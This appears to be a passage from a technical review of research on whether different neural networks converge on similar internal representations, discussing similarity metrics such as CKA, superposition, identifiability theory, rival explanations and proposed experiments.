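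Runs can end with different feature geometries even with the same reward. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe a small task with three features, where the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on whether a run starts above or below a threshold. If each run starts below the threshold with probability q, two runs end with the same feature geometry with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.3, this is 58%.

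### An argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for convergence between images and text. They imagine a world made up of discrete events. Each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and different events produce different ones, so neither record loses any information. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. It scores a pair by the dot product of two vectors from the same encoder f. As in word2vec, the best score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant:

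f(x_a)·f(x_b) = PMI(x_a, x_b) + c.

Two images occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so the PMI values are the same in both modalities. The constant cancels when we compute squared distances from dot products. The distance between two images' representations must therefore equal the distance between those of the matching sentences, so the image and text representations differ only by a rigid motion. Rigid motions are a much narrower class than the invertible matrices, and the ambiguity is limited to them because the learner uses a single encoder for both members of a pair.

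In the two-word language, a single set of vectors can't reproduce the PMI matrix. Adding the constant 0.223 to every entry gives entries of 0.693 and −0.693, which the one-dimensional vectors 0.833 and −0.833 fit exactly. Pictures of two objects with the same co-occurrence probabilities would get the same two numbers, apart from a possible swap of signs. Adding a constant doesn't make an exact fit possible for every matrix, so the argument also assumes that the world is smooth enough for one.

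Real images and sentences don't contain the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They tested the effect of missing information by giving language models longer or shorter summaries of detailed image descriptions. Longer summaries made the language models' representations more similar to the vision models', as we would expect from the argument.

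Photographers and writers also choose different events to record. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so "banana" and "yellow" may have a lower PMI in text than in photographs, even if every photograph and sentence is accurate. More data would only make this difference clearer. Many of the models in the comparison also don't use a contrastive loss, since the language models predict tokens and some of the vision models classify images or fill in missing parts.

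Huh and colleagues found the predicted pattern for colours. They calculated the PMI between colours of nearby pixels in small photographs and drew a map that placed strongly associated colours close together. Maps based on two language models' vectors for 20 colour words looked roughly the same, and all of them resembled a standard map of human colour perception. But colour has only three dimensions, so agreement is easier than for whole scenes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on what representations in general are converging to.

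### Why similarity studies disagree

Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole geometry of two representations. We subtract the average vector from each model's representations and compute the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

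CKA is 1 when the two models' tables of pairwise similarities are proportional. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, but CKA also depends on how far apart all the inputs are. If one model compresses long distances more than short ones, every input can keep the same neighbours while CKA falls.

Studies of convergence have reached conflicting conclusions with these scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected neighbour overlap and CKA for chance agreement. After the correction, overlap still increased with model size but CKA mostly did not, and they concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared models on up to a million image–caption pairs and found that the increase weakened on larger sets. They interpret an overlap of about 1% as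 coarse, partial agreement, even though it is far above chance.

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from using criteria of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. So evidence about neighbours can't establish the agreement on all distances that the PMI argument predicts.

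Measured similarity also depends on the size of the test set. With 256 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may share only a broad topic with it, but with 16,384 they can be close matches. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with the smaller set to 0.0085 with the larger one. Chance agreement fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to 14 times. For Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed, the overlap hardly changed. These models, which share their data, architecture and objective, therefore agree on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, as we would expect if those shared conditions cause the agreement.

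The correction for chance may explain the missing trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it. Chance agreement under CKA rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, and the largest of these chance levels can grow faster with model size than the score does. For the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed depth, the correction did not change the correlation's sign in any of the four families they tested. But LLaMA-1 had only three sizes, and another way of normalising the activations changed the correlation for the BLOOMZ family from 0.70 to −1.00. These trends are therefore weak evidence for or against global convergence.

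### Identical features, different scores

Superposition makes similarity scores harder to interpret. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that store the same n features in m < n neurons. Their activations are y = Az and y′ = A′z, where z is the shared feature vector and the matrices A and A′ differ. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA depends only on AᵀA and A′ᵀA′, which describe how the feature directions overlap. For independent random matrices, CKA is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks with 1,000 neurons each and the same 10,000 features would score only about 0.09.

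Networks that share fewer features can have higher similarity scores than networks that share more, if they compress their features less. This offers another explanation for the trend with model size. Wider networks may score higher because they have more room for the same shared features.

If the features are sparse enough, a decoder can recover them from either network. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on simulated networks, and comparing the recovered features restored much of the lost similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, autoencoder features also matched better than raw activations. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon and Klindt, 2025) reports a similar increase in small artificial models. The instability of sparse autoencoders affects these results for real networks. Independent random matrices are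 also close to a worst case, since training may lead similar networks to arrange their features similarly.

Where the linear identifiability theorem applies, an invertible matrix relates the two models' last-layer representations. Independent random compressions of the same features are almost never related this way, so they can't explain low similarity scores in that case. They can still explain low scores in hidden layers or between models with different predictions.

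### What makes separate runs agree?

Shi and colleagues studied two simple models in which they could work out exactly what different networks' representations have in common. The first is a linear autoencoder, x̂ = WEx, with representation Ex. The representations of any two optimal solutions are related by an invertible matrix. Training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW at its starting value. For example, with a single coordinate, the encoder weight e and decoder weight w satisfy ew = 1 at the optimum. If e² − w² starts at 0, both weights end at 1, but if it starts at 3.75, training ends with e = 2 and w = 0.5. With several coordinates, different starting weights stretch the representation along different directions, and more data can't remove the difference.

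Weight decay selects one solution up to a rotation. In experiments without it, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the criteria Shi and colleagues had set in advance for agreement on neighbours or CKA. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sample sizes, the runs without weight decay still reliably represented the same subspace of the data.

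The second model compares InfoNCE with another contrastive loss, called the spectral loss. In a small artificial world, both losses learn the same order of distances but different distances. Where InfoNCE learns a squared distance D, the spectral loss learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is the temperature. With t = 0.5, the squared distances 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. All neighbours stay the same, but CKA remains below 1 even with unlimited data. Agreement on the exact order also needs a great deal of data. Among eight test inputs, the order matched in none of 96 pairs of runs with 268 million examples and in 94 pairs with 17 billion.

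Real networks followed these predictions only partly. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, and found that weight decay made the geometry of a linear output stage agree between runs. But with 250,000 images, all 96 pairs trained without weight decay also agreed on neighbours, which Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't do reliably. The contrastive prediction failed more clearly, as all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on neighbours. After the best linear adjustment of the distances, an increasing function removed only 15% of the remaining difference in the typical pair, whereas the theory implies 100%. The two models show that the training procedure and the objective can determine which properties agree between networks, but they don't yet predict which will agree in practice.

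### Rival explanations

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Larger models can come closer to the optimum, more tasks leave fewer suitable representations, and networks favour simple solutions. More tasks can help to meet the diversity condition, but if the network reads every answer linearly from the representation, two representations can still differ by an invertible matrix, however many tasks there are. Any closer match must come from a preference for simple solutions or some other effect of training.

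Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, propose that the randomness of training does this. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain their theorem in detail for deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using small random batches, and its average effect resembles adding a small penalty on the squared size of the gradient. Take a network ŷ = W₂W₁x whose targets contain noise that is independent of the input and equally strong in every coordinate. At the optimum, the penalty is proportional to

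a‖W₂‖² + b·E‖W₁x‖²,

where a and b are positive constants and E denotes an average over inputs. Braun and colleagues derived a sum of the same form from noise in the weights. The second term depends on the hidden vector W₁x and not on W₁ alone, so it makes no difference in which coordinates the input arrives.

For example, suppose two networks must output two independent quantities with equal variance, and one network receives the second quantity multiplied by ten. Under the gradient penalty, both networks represent the two quantities on the same scale. Under weight decay, which penalises ‖W₁‖² instead, the network with the rescaled input represents the second quantity 3.2 times as strongly as the first. Weight decay can therefore make two runs on the same data agree, as Shi and colleagues found, but stop networks from agreeing when they receive the data in different forms.

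In this theory, almost all optimal solutions are unaligned, and the alignment comes entirely from training. The theorem is too strong for real networks, since it implies a CKA of 1 between every layer of one network and every layer of another, while Ziyin and Chuang cite measured values of around 0.2. They also list conditions under which the theorem fails, including weight decay, different information in the two data sets and convergence to a poor solution. Most large networks meet at least one of these conditions.

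Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) put more weight on what networks share before training starts. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks agree where their data, architectures and objectives impose similar constraints. "Umwelt" is biologists' term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, and more brain capacity wouldn't give it human vision. Current vision models learn from photographs that people took, often with categories that people named, and most use one of two families of architecture. Their similarity may therefore reflect a narrow sample of possible networks. On this account, some differences between networks are useful adaptations and will not disappear with scale.

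This is compatible with identifiability theory, which guarantees agreement only under shared conditions, but it conflicts with the stronger claim that all capable systems converge on one representation. Most of the evidence that Bosch and colleagues cite concerns animals and people, but they also note that many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Their hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because almost any pattern of partial agreement could reflect some overlap in constraints.

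*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) provides evidence against equal predictions as a general explanation for similar representations. It compares image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. On ImageNet, more resistant networks had more similar representations just before the output layer, according to four similarity measures. But their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, so growing agreement between predictions does not explain the increase in similarity there. Retraining the output layers brought the predictions closer together, so the differences came largely from those layers. On two other data sets, greater resistance did not consistently make the representations more similar.

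### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether equal predictions cause the similarity by training many networks on the same data with several optimisers and measuring how much each pair's log-odds differ. If equal predictions are the cause, pairs with closer log-odds should have higher CCA scores at the last layer, regardless of optimiser. If the training procedure matters more, pairs trained with the same optimiser should have higher scores than pairs trained with different ones, even when their log-odds are further apart.

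Changing only the weight decay would test where the shared distances come from. Linear identifiability predicts that CCA will stay high as long as the log-odds match, but it allows CKA to change. The theory of Ziyin and colleagues predicts more specifically that networks receiving linearly transformed versions of the same inputs will have hidden layers with similar geometry if there is no weight decay, and that adding weight decay will make those layers less alike.

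Comparing networks of several widths could show whether less superposition explains the trend with size. If it does, raw scores should rise with width while the similarity of the recovered features stays roughly constant. It would be best to start with artificial data whose features are known, because unstable autoencoders could otherwise hide the result.

Bosch and colleagues propose testing networks far outside the usual range, including ones trained on smell or echolocation and ones with unusual architectures. If these networks became more similar to ordinary vision models as they grew, even when their data and tasks had little in common, that would support the idea of a universal representation. If they formed separate groups that stayed apart even with larger models and more data, the constraints that current networks share would better explain their similarity.
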